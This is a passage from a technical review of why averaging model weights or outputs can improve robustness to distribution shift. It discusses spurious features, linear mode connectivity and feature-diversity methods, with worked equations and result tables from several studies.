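Lin and colleagues compared heat maps from the pre-trained, fine-tuned and averaged CLIP models. They concluded that the pre-trained and fine-tuned models rely on different features and that the averaged model uses a more diverse set. Their main text supports this with example images but doesn't measure how often or how much the maps differ.

A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features it uses there. A dog's shape and its fur colour occupy the same pixels, so a model that used only shape and a model that used only fur colour could produce the same map. Two models could also produce different maps while both relying on invariant features, for example if one used a dog's ears and the other its legs.

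A heat map also depends on the class it is computed for. In the example of the brown dog on grass, the grass adds 0.6 to the logit for cow and nothing to the logit for dog. The grass causes the mistake, but it would show up only in the heat map for cow and would be dark in the map for dog.

The averaged model's broader heat map is also weak evidence, because a blend of two maps that peak in different places, even by chance, will cover more of the image. Heat maps are most useful for suggesting what to test next. If a map highlights the grass, one can replace the grass with sand and see whether the prediction changes.

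### Networks from different starting points

Lin and colleagues also cite *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), in which Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks with the same architecture and training data learn different features when their random starting weights differ. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved this for two-layer networks. In their theory, most images contain several features that would each identify the class, and the rest contain only one.

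This happens because the cross-entropy training signal shrinks as a network becomes more confident in the correct class. If the network assigns probability $q$ to the correct class, the signal on that class's logit is $1-q$, which is 0.5 when $q = 0.5$ and only 0.01 when $q = 0.99$. The network first learns the feature its starting weights favour, and once it can use that feature to classify most images confidently, little training signal remains for learning the others. A network with different starting weights can learn a different feature first, so an ensemble of the two covers more features.

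A network could learn to rely on a background that always matches the label in training as easily as on a real part of the animal. But the theory covers features that really identify the class and accuracy on ordinary test data, so it doesn't show that networks divide up spurious features in the same way.

A bigger problem is that most of these networks were trained separately, and averaging the weights of separately trained networks generally fails, as the ImageNet experiments in the first section showed. The networks whose weights people do average, such as those in WiSE-FT pairs and soups, share a long period of pre-training. Lin and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits has the same limitation, because it used two networks with different starting weights and averaged their outputs. This is good evidence of varied features in output-space ensembles, but it may not apply to weight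 averages.

### Image classifiers with planted cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied whether a low-loss straight line can join networks that rely on different cues. Their definition of a shared mechanism uses interventions, each of which changes one property of the images and leaves the rest alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change does not raise its loss:

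$$\mathcal{L}(f(D;\theta)) = \mathbb{E}_a\,\mathcal{L}(f(D_a;\theta)),$$

where $D_a$ is the dataset $D$ with that property set to a random value $a$. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

Lubana and colleagues controlled the cues by adding them to the images themselves. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with an added box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position indicated the class. They trained one network with boxes and another without. They found a curved path of low loss between the two networks but no straight one, even after reordering the hidden units to match.

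In another experiment, closer to WiSE-FT, networks were trained on images with boxes and then fine-tuned on images without them. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original, and both responded to the box in much the same way. At a high learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

The accuracies below come from a related experiment, in which 60% of the original training images had boxes and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without boxes. For the last column, Lubana and colleagues kept the box but replaced the picture with one from another class, so high accuracy there means that the network was relying on the box.

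| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The ordinary networks could recognise the objects but relied on the box whenever there was one. The paper's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds one loss term that creates a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and another that pulls together the network's internal representations of each class with and without the box.

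The importance of the barrier term varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, either term alone brought accuracy with random boxes to about 69, but without the barrier term the network still relied somewhat on the box, scoring 24.4 with the wrong picture. The barrier term seems to have been essential on a harder dataset with 100 classes, where removing it raised the wrong-picture score from 14.6 to 81.6.

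If CLIP behaves like these networks, the fine-tuned model in a WiSE-FT pair probably keeps many of the pre-trained model's cues. But the fine-tuning images in this experiment had no boxes, so nothing in them discouraged use of the box or offered a new cue in its place. ImageNet, by contrast, has many cues of its own. The experiment shows that an old cue can survive fine-tuning, but not whether a network can learn a new one while staying linearly connected to the model it started from.

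### Language models with different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern without planting any cues. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

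A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. That shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", and the diagnostic dataset HANS contains many of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that their models' accuracy on these word-overlap cases ranged from 5% to 55%, with chance at 50%.

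Juneja and colleagues had no formal definition of a shared mechanism. They treated models as using the same strategy if they performed similarly on diagnostic tests. To measure connectivity, they started from the barrier height between two sets of weights. Write $L(\alpha)$ for the loss at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from the first set to the second. The barrier height is the most that the loss rises above a straight-line interpolation between its values at the two ends:

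$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\big[L(\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\,L(0) - \alpha\,L(1)\big].$$

Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any part of the line. Suppose that the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The barrier between the endpoints is zero, because the loss never rises above 1.0. But the loss at the third point is 0.2 higher than at the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

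Grouping the models by convexity gap on in-distribution data gave two clusters, the smaller with 12 models. The table also gives results for QQP, where models decide whether two questions are duplicates, and for its diagnostic set PAWS-QQP, which scrambles word order.

| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ID, accuracy | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1 | 9.6 |
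| QQP | ID, F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 |

The MNLI clusters differ by half a point ID and by 20.5 points on the word-overlap cases. Neither cluster is better on every test, since models in the smaller one tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests whether models wrongly assume that a sentence implies any grammatical phrase within it. The clusters therefore lean towards different shortcuts, one based on grammar and the other on words regardless of their order. On the spurious feature view, averaging models from different clusters should work well, but the barrier between them makes their weight average worse on ID data.

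The evidence from other models is weaker. The QQP clusters differ little on the diagnostic test, and relative to the spread between models, they differ more on ID data than on that test. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer, showed no clear clusters. CLIP was also pre-trained extensively, so it might behave more like RoBERTa, though it is a different kind of model.

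Averaging also helped somewhat within the smaller MNLI cluster. On the line between two models that did badly on word overlap, the OOD loss fell well below its value at the ends, but accuracy did not consistently rise. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an averaged model can have a lower loss by making the same mistakes with less confidence.

### How connected networks can still differ

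Together, the two studies suggest a trade-off that complicates the spurious feature view, since the networks whose weights can be averaged may be the least likely to rely on different cues. Similarly, in the DiWA experiments, using different initial classifiers made the models more diverse but their weight average less accurate.

The trade-off is not absolute. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line joins them, even after their units are reordered. This does not imply that networks joined by such a line are mechanistically similar.

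Lubana and colleagues do prove a result in the other direction for a small network with one hidden layer. If two such networks fit the training data perfectly but rely on attributes of different complexity, no low-loss straight line joins their weights. Complexity here is the number of straight pieces the boundary between classes needs. The proof shows that the loss can stay flat along the line only if each training image switches on the same hidden units in both networks, and that attributes of different complexity switch units on at different rates. The result does not cover attributes of similar complexity, as they acknowledge. Whether background and fur are similarly complex for a model like CLIP is an open question.

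A linear example shows that connected models can easily rely on different features. Let two cues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the label on every training example, and let the prediction be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights (1, 0) use only $x_1$ and the weights (0, 1) use only $x_2$, but both predict perfectly in training, and so does every point on the line between them.

CLIP is a less extreme case. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only its final layer, the halfway average still did better on the ImageNet variants than either of the two models. Cross-entropy is convex in the final layer's weights, so there can be no loss barrier between the two models on any dataset. They also share an encoder, so they can differ only in how much weight they give to each of its features. That difference was enough for averaging to help, although the result does not show whether the features that mattered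 were spurious.

Parents may therefore use the same cues to different degrees. Suppose that shape adds 0.4 to the logit for dog in both models. Model A gives background a strength of 0.5 and fur 0.1, and model B does the reverse. For a brown dog on grass, the logits for dog, cow and camel are:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly background | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Cow |
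| B, mostly fur | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Camel |
| Average of outputs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Models A and B both respond to both cues, so neither is invariant to a change in background or fur. They are therefore mechanistically similar under Lubana and colleagues' definition, yet averaging them still corrects their mistakes. On a training image of a black dog on a floor, A, B and their average all assign the dog class a logit of 1.0. A connectivity test on training data could not distinguish them.

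The BERT results leave room for differences of this kind. Within the larger MNLI cluster, accuracy on the word-overlap cases had a standard deviation of 11 points. Juneja and colleagues note that models nearer the cluster's boundary behave slightly more like those outside it. Linear connectivity seems to limit, but not eliminate, differences in the cues that two networks use. This weakens the version of the spurious feature explanation in which each parent relies on a separate set of features, but it does not rule out one in which the parents rely on features to different degrees.

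### Features inside the averaged network

The other half of the claim is that the average uses what both parents learned. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the internal activations of averaged networks with those of their parents. They call two networks layerwise linearly feature connected if, at every layer $\ell$ and for every $\alpha$,

$$c\, f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

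for some positive number $c$. In words, the average's activations point in the same direction as the average of the parents' activations.

They tested this on image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some pairs of networks shared the first part of their training, and others trained separately before an algorithm reordered one network's units to match the other's. For linearly connected pairs, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation was close to 1 in nearly every layer. The parent networks' activations were clearly less similar to each other, so the result was not just due to averaging two near-identical networks. Separately trained pairs without linear connectivity did not have the property.

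It is easiest to see how this can happen by following one layer. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the parents' activations and $W_A$ and $W_B$ the weights of the next layer. If the averaged network's activations are halfway between the parents', its next layer computes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + W_A h_B + W_B h_A\big).$$

The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other's activations. If their sum equals that of the first two, the result is the average of what the parents compute. Zhou and colleagues call this condition commutativity. Relu must also preserve the average, which it does when a unit is on in both networks. For example, inputs of 2 and 4 give 3 whether averaging or relu comes first, but inputs of 2 and −4 give 0 if averaging comes first and 1 if relu does.

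*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes a different pattern to explain why widening networks makes them linearly connected. Here the two mixed terms vanish, as they would if each network ignored the other's activations. With $\lambda$ as the share of network $A$ in the weight average, layer $\ell$ of the averaged network is

$$\lambda^{\ell} f_\ell(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)^{\ell} f_\ell(\theta_B).$$

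The averaged network again acts like an ensemble of its parents, weighting them equally at $\lambda = 0.5$. The weighting becomes unequal quickly as $\lambda$ moves away from 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and three layers, it weights the parents' logits 27 to 1, whereas layerwise linear feature connectivity would give 3 to 1.

WiSE-FT looks more like the gradual pattern. Its mean accuracy on the variants peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$. In a plain 12-layer network with the exponential pattern, that $\alpha$ would give the fine-tuned model a weight of less than 1%, so the average should score about the same as the zero-shot model. WiSE-FT's average scored 5.4 points higher. The comparison is rough because CLIP is not a plain stack of layers.

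These results support the idea that a weight average blends its parents' features. But they come from comparatively small networks on ordinary test data, and the property can hold only approximately for WiSE-FT. If it held exactly at the final layer, weight averages and output averages would always make the same predictions, and there would be no TTF images (those that both parents get right and the average gets wrong).

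Zhou and colleagues also use "feature" in a different sense, comparing whole vectors of activations. Two vectors could differ because the models rely on different cues or because of random variation from training. High cosine similarity shows that the averaged model's activations are a mixture of the original models' activations, whatever cues those reflect.

### A measurement of cue reliance

One could test directly whether linearly connected networks can rely on different cues by planting cues in the training images. One could take a network pre-trained on plain images and fine-tune two copies, each on images where a different box indicates the class. If the copies stayed linearly connected while each relied on its own box, linear connectivity would not require shared cues. One could then average their weights and test the averaged model on images where the boxes indicate different wrong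 classes.

For CLIP, the measurement has to cover natural cues and show how strongly each model relies on them. For each cue $j$, an experimenter would edit images so that the cue matches a wrong class, and record how far the gap between the logits of the correct class and that wrong class falls. Call the mean fall $r_j$. If the values are not negative, a single number summarises how widely a model spreads its reliance:

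$$N = \frac{\big(\sum_j r_j\big)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}.$$

$N$ is 1 for a model that uses one cue and equals the number of cues for a model that uses all of them equally. Models A and B above each have $N = 0.36/0.26 \approx 1.4$, and their averaged model has $N = 2$. If B had relied mostly on background, as A does, the averaged model would also have had $N \approx 1.4$. When cues are equally reliable and fail independently, $N$ replaces the number of features in the earlier formula for variance over environments, so a higher $N$ means fewer errors from several cues misleading at once.

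The experimenter would also need several fine-tuning runs to tell real differences in $r_j$ from chance. Choosing the cues is harder. The sparse autoencoder that Morelli and colleagues applied to CLIP could suggest candidates, since it lists the features active on each image. Their results offer little support for the spurious feature view. SAE-FT penalises new features during fine-tuning, yet did about as well as WiSE-FT on the variants. A single model can apparently reach that accuracy without any deliberate effort to add features, although the penalty does not forbid new ones and some of the features it suppresses may be harmful.

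If the spurious feature explanation is right, these measurements on many pairs of models with similar accuracy should show that the average has a higher $N$ than its parents, that pairs with a larger rise in $N$ gain more under shift, and that the extra gain disappears when the experimenter makes the cues neutral. If the parents relied on the same cues in the same proportions, $N$ would not rise, and the gains would have to come from something else, such as cancelled random errors or recovered pre-trained knowledge.

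## When diversifying spurious features improves accuracy

Planting cues in images makes it easier to test whether more varied cues help. Lin and colleagues did this in MultiColorMNIST, a dataset built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image contains a digit and 32 coloured patches. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, and each patch is a spurious feature with ten possible colours. In the training data, the digit determines the colour of every patch. For example, when the digit is a 5, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow.

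At test time, as in the theoretical model described earlier, each patch keeps its training colour with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes one of the ten colours at random. The patches change independently, and a larger $p$ means a larger shift.

Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, with two layers and 64 hidden units, from different random starting weights. They then combined each pair's outputs. They also built SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches show the same colour and so amount to one cue. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 random seeds:

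| $p$ | 32 colours, model 1 | 32 colours, model 2 | 32 colours, ensemble | One colour, model 1 | One colour, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

With 32 colours, the ensemble beats both its members at every level of shift shown. The gain is largest around $p = 0.7$, at almost 7 points, and falls below 3 points at $p = 0.9$. With one colour, there is no gain at any level.

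Larger ensembles do better still. In a separate run at $p = 0.8$, a single network scored 49.3, and ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks scored 56.0, 62.0, 63.5 and 64.9. With one colour, an ensemble of 16 networks did no better than a single network.

Lin and colleagues also tested which patches the networks relied on by blacking out patches and recording how much the predictions changed. Each network responded to only some of the patches, and the ensemble responded to more of them. The ensemble's broader response is almost automatic, since it adds up its members' outputs. The result for individual networks is better evidence than the heat maps in the previous section, because it comes from changing a known cue and measuring the effect.

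These are all output-space ensembles. Lin and colleagues left weight averaging on this dataset to future work because they had no suitable pre-trained model for it.

### What the networks are voting on

The single-colour results show what those networks learned. The colour matches the digit with probability $1-p$, plus a one-in-ten chance of a match when the colour is random:

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{10} = 1 - 0.9p.$$

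At $p = 0.8$ the formula gives 28%, and the networks scored 27.9%. It matches their scores to within about half a point at every level of shift tested, so the networks apparently relied on the colour and ignored the digit.

The 32-colour networks may do much the same with several patches at once. At $p = 0.8$, each patch points to the correct digit on 28% of images and to any particular wrong digit on 8%. A classifier that used no information from the digit itself and counted all 32 patches equally would be right on about 89% of images, far more than even the ensemble of 16 networks.

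So part, perhaps all, of the ensemble's gain may come from pooling cues that still carry some information. In the example of the brown dog on grass, both cues were wrong and averaging helped only because they disagreed, but in MultiColorMNIST, using more patches also adds more correct votes.

A test at $p = 1$ would separate the two effects, because the colours would be random and any accuracy above 10% would have to come from the digit. The largest shift in the experiment was $p = 0.9$, where accuracy was 26% and falling by about 11 points for each 0.05 increase in $p$. That trend suggests that the digit contributes little. Blanking out the digit while keeping the patches would also test this.

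Accuracy levels off between 4 and 16 networks, well short of 89%. If each network picked its patches at random, a large ensemble would come close to counting all the patches equally, so the shortfall suggests that the networks favour many of the same patches.

### Cues that change together

Both the theory and MultiColorMNIST assume that cues change independently. An example with three classes, which Lin and colleagues use in their theory, shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Each of two models uses two invariant features and three spurious ones. The models share no features, and each feature counts as one vote, so their average has four invariant votes and six spurious ones. A spurious feature points to each of the two wrong classes with probability $p/3$.

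Now suppose that all six spurious features change together, so that they always point to the same class. With probability $2p/3$, that class is wrong. A single model then has three votes for the wrong class and two for the right one, and the average has six against four, so both are wrong. When the features point to the right class, both are correct. Averaging therefore leaves the error rate unchanged at $2p/3$.

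There is an intermediate case in which the three features within each model change together, but the two models' sets change independently. A single model still errs with probability $2p/3$. The average errs only when both sets point to the same wrong class, because if they point to different ones, each gets three votes against four for the right class. The probability of that is

$$2\left(\frac{p}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{2p^2}{9}.$$

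If all the features change independently, the error rates come from counting every way in which they can point. At $p = 0.9$, with a tie counted as half an error, the rates for the three cases are:

| How the spurious features change | Single model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Together within each model, independently between models | 60% | 18% |
| All together | 60% | 60% |

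Each feature misleads on 60% of images in all three rows. Dependence between one model's features and the other's removes the gain. Dependence among the features within each model makes both models much worse, but it also leaves more errors for averaging to correct.

SingleColorMNIST is an example of the last row, since its 32 patches always change together. DiWA's claim that averaging cannot help when correlations change is correct in this limiting case. Photographs probably fall somewhere in between. Moving an animal from a field to a beach changes the background, lighting and typical colours together. If one model relied on the background and another on the lighting, they would use different features but often be misled at the same time.

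### Spreading reliance and adding cues

It is easy to read the spurious feature explanation as saying that a model should learn as many spurious features as it can. The theory does not support that. For a model with $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, Lin and colleagues show that accuracy under shift rises with

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

The numerator is the right class's average lead over a wrong class, and the denominator reflects how much that lead varies. The table applies this ratio to a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features at $p = 0.9$ and gives approximate accuracies.

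| Model | $t$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $7/\sqrt{20} = 1.57$ | 94% |
| Averaged with a model that has different invariant features and the same spurious ones | $14/\sqrt{80} = 1.57$ | 94% |
| Averaged with a model that has the same invariant features and different spurious ones | $14/\sqrt{40} = 2.21$ | 99% |
| Original model plus 20 more spurious features | $9/\sqrt{40} = 1.42$ | 92% |
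| Original model plus 5 more invariant features | $12/\sqrt{20} = 2.68$ | 99.9% |

Averaging with a model that has different spurious features helps because it spreads the same total reliance over 40 features instead of 20. Adding 20 spurious features at full strength to a single network doubles its total reliance on them, which lowers accuracy. In this example, extra spurious features keep lowering $t$ until there are $n_v/(1-p) = 50$ of them. Beyond that, pooling many weakly informative cues starts to help.

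In the second row, the average has twice as many invariant features but is no more accurate, because the theory assumes that every invariant feature is present in every image and always points to the right class. Under that assumption, two different invariant features are worth no more than one counted twice. Real invariant features can be hidden or ambiguous, so having more of them can help. Because the theory excludes this main alternative by assumption, it cannot show that gains on photographs come from spurious features.

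### A much weaker partner

Lin and colleagues also ask what happens when one model is much worse than the other. They keep the first model at 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, with $p = 0.9$, and give the second 0 to 5 invariant and 0 to 20 spurious features. The models share no features. The ensemble beats the first model in most cases, but does worse when the second is much weaker.

If the partner has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones, the ensemble has 5 invariant and 40 spurious features, so $t$ is 1.42, as in the fourth row of the table. The first model alone is more accurate than this ensemble.

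The partner does not need to be much better than this. A partner with a single invariant feature raises the ensemble's $t$ to $10/\sqrt{40} = 1.58$, just above the first model's 1.57, even though it would score only about 68% by itself.

The harm also depends on giving both models equal weight. If the partner without invariant features gets a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.5, $t$ rises to 1.63, slightly better than the first model alone. A small weight helps because the partner's cues still point to the right class more often than to either wrong one. This is one reason to choose the mixing coefficient in WiSE-FT based on how good each model is.

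### Training models to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble learn different cues only by chance, but some methods force them to. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies two of the best known, D-BAT and DivDis. Both train several models to fit the labelled training data but make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set of images, in the hope that at least one model learns the invariant feature. Someone then has to pick that model, for example by using a few labelled test images. Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect choice, so their results are the best that these methods could achieve.

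D-BAT trains the second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image, whereas DivDis trains the two models to make statistically independent predictions, which in a balanced two-class task means disagreeing on half the images.

Which definition works depends on the unlabelled images. Suppose there are two classes, and the first model follows a spurious cue that is right on a fraction $r$ of the unlabelled images. A perfect model would disagree with the first one on a fraction $1-r$. D-BAT therefore targets the perfect model only when $r = 0$, and DivDis only when $r = 0.5$. If $r = 0.5$ and the second model disagrees with the first on every unlabelled image, it follows the spurious cue with the labels reversed and is right on half of these images.

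Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The training images always paired 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Each method did best near its predicted value of $r$, and its accuracy was up to 30 points lower at values farther away.

They also proved that diversity alone does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose that two test images both show dogs, and three models label them (dog, cat), (cat, dog) and (cat, cat). Any two of these models agree on at most one image, so the set is diverse, but no model is right on more than half. More generally, for $n$ test images in a two-class task, there can be $2n-1$ models this diverse, all with accuracy of 50% or less.

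In practice, the choice of network mattered more than the number of models. One of the tests used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* also uses. As *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023) describes it, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Benoit and colleagues used a harder version in which all of them do. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background:

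| Method and network | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| DivDis, ResNet-50 with self-supervised pre-training | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |

These were the second-best networks for each method, and adding more models did not close the gap to the best networks. That gap was 10 to 20 points across the Waterbirds and Office-Home tests. The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment designed to show this, D-BAT scored 89.2 with a simple network and 56.7 with a ResNet-18 when it used one set of unlabelled images. With another set, it scored 55.4 with the simple network and 77.0 with the ResNet-18.

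The apparent conflict with MultiColorMNIST, where going from 1 to 16 networks raised accuracy by more than 15 points, comes from how the methods use the models. D-BAT and DivDis pick one model, so an extra model helps only if it is better than all the others. An ensemble combines the models, so even a mediocre extra one can help if it makes different errors from the others.

### Richer features need a classifier that can choose

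Another approach is to collect many features first and decide which ones to use afterwards. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen et al., 2026) proposes one such method, called DOREEN. It trains several networks at once, with a penalty for learning similar features, and joins their features into one list. A new final layer then learns how much weight to give each feature.

Leng and colleagues trained this final layer in several ways, which helps to separate the value of having more features from the value of choosing well among them. The methods included ordinary training and V-REx, which uses training data from several environments and penalises differences in loss between them. This penalty discourages reliance on features that work better in some environments than others. They tested the methods on three versions of ColoredMNIST. Colour predicts the training label better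 than the digit's shape does in the first version and worse in the second, and the third has an extreme spurious correlation.

| Dataset | Final layer | Features from one ordinary network | DOREEN features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour more predictive | Ordinary | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Colour more predictive | V-REx | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Shape more predictive | Ordinary | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Shape more predictive | V-REx | 81.2 | 85.6 |
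| Extreme correlation | Ordinary | 10.0 | 18.6 |
| Extreme correlation | V-REx | 49.0 | 56.7 |

In the first row, both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes, because colour usually points to the wrong class at test time. In that row, richer features raised accuracy by about 5 points, while changing how the final layer was trained raised it by more than 53, even with the ordinary network's features. Those features already included the digit's shape, but the ordinary network's final layer relied more on colour.

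The paper also tests V-REx on features from other kinds of ensemble. On the first dataset, a standard ensemble of separately trained networks scored 65.4, no better than the single network's 66.0, and DiWA scored 59.0. On the extreme version, the standard ensemble scored 51.5 and DiWA scored 52.6, compared with 49.0 for the single network. DiWA's low score on the first dataset may be weak evidence about weight averaging in general, since the method was designed for networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

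Some earlier methods for learning rich features look for new features in the training images that a first network misclassifies. Leng and colleagues prove that one of these methods, FeAT, learns nothing new if the first network's training loss is low enough. When trained with V-REx on the extreme version of ColoredMNIST, FeAT scored 49.7, about the same as the ordinary network. A strong spurious cue can let the first network classify so many images correctly that these methods have too few left from which to learn a better feature.

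Features can also be diverse without being informative. Leng and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct features in a representation. An untrained network with random weights scored close to the maximum. Leng and colleagues therefore define rich features as both diverse and informative.

### Evidence from photographs and language

Leng and colleagues also tested DOREEN on three real-world datasets: Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals), FMoW (satellite images) and iWildCam (the camera-trap photographs from the first section). For one measurement, they refitted the final layer on labelled data in which the spurious correlation does not hold, so the score mostly reflects how good the invariant features are.

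| Dataset | Final layer | Ordinary features | DOREEN features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Refitted on shifted data | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | V-REx | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | Refitted on shifted data | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | V-REx | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | Refitted on shifted data | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | V-REx | 28.8 | 30.5 |

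The gains after refitting suggest that training for diversity found somewhat better invariant features. The largest gain, with V-REx on Camelyon17, is the least certain because scores there varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. On Camelyon17, refitting the final layer again mattered more than adding features. With ordinary features, accuracy reached 95.1 once labelled data was used to identify the reliable ones.

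These datasets do not list their spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images with varying numbers of known spurious correlations, then tested them on kinds that had not appeared in fine-tuning. Both models became more accurate on the new kinds as the number of correlations in fine-tuning rose.

They also became less accurate on images without spurious correlations. The authors suspect that the models had learned shortcuts for the difficult cases. The diversity was in the training data of a single model, so the result does not show that averages have the same drawback. It is still a reason to check gains on images with misleading cues against performance on ordinary ones.

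Training networks to be diverse does not always work better than relying on the chance differences between separately trained networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports that ensembles of separately trained networks were a strong baseline on shifted data. Penalizing similar internal representations beat this baseline by a substantial margin in image classification. In language modelling, neither that penalty nor several other ways of encouraging diversity did better than the plain ensembles.

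None of these results on photographs came from averaging the weights of models whose spurious cues were known. The results are evidence about whether diversity is useful, but they don't show how much diversity there is between a pair of models like CLIP and its fine-tuned version.

### When averaging helps, does nothing or harms

A simple calculation brings these cases together. Consider the margin between the right class and one wrong class. Suppose that across shifted images the two models' margins have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with $\mu_1$ the larger, and that both have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $c$. The average of their outputs has mean margin $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. If the margins are normally distributed and $\mu_1$ is positive, the average beats the better model when

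$$\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1} > \sqrt{2(1+c)} - 1.$$

With independent margins, the weaker model's mean must be at least 41% of the stronger one's. With a correlation of 0.5 it must be at least 73%, and with a correlation of 1 averaging cannot help. The table gives accuracies for $\sigma = 1$:

| Mean margins | Better model | Average, $c = 0$ | Average, $c = 0.5$ | Average, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
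| 0.5 and 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 72% | 69% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 69% | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 31% | 24% | 28% | 31% |

In the first row, averaging helps to the extent that the models' cues fail on different examples. In the second, one model is too weak for equal weighting to help. The third resembles the earlier correlation-shift example, in which averaging made a model that was usually wrong even less accurate. Diverse cues do the most harm there because averaging them removes the few correct predictions that a single model makes by chance.

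MultiColorMNIST cannot produce the third row, because its random colours can make a cue useless but cannot make it point reliably to a wrong digit. At $p = 0.8$, each patch is wrong on 72% of images, but its errors are spread over nine digits, so it still indicates the right digit more often than any particular wrong one. In a two-class task, the errors of a cue that was wrong on 72% of images would all point to the one wrong class, and pooling many such cues would lower accuracy unless the invariant features were strong enough to outweigh them.

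## Whether an overconfident model spoils the average

Most of the calculations so far are for two models that produce logits of similar size. If one model's logits are much larger, the average mostly follows that model, whether or not that model is right. Lin and colleagues argue that this happens in WiSE-FT because fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident. They designed BANG (balanced averaging) to prevent it.

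### How a difference in scale weakens the average

For the brown dog on grass, the background model outputs logits of (0.4, 0.6, 0) for dog, cow and camel, and the fur model outputs (0.4, 0, 0.6). If the fur model's logits were three times as large, at (1.2, 0, 1.8), it would still predict camel, only more confidently. But the average would become (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), so the prediction after averaging would also be camel. Averaging gives the correct answer, dog, only if the fur model's logits are between half and twice their original size.

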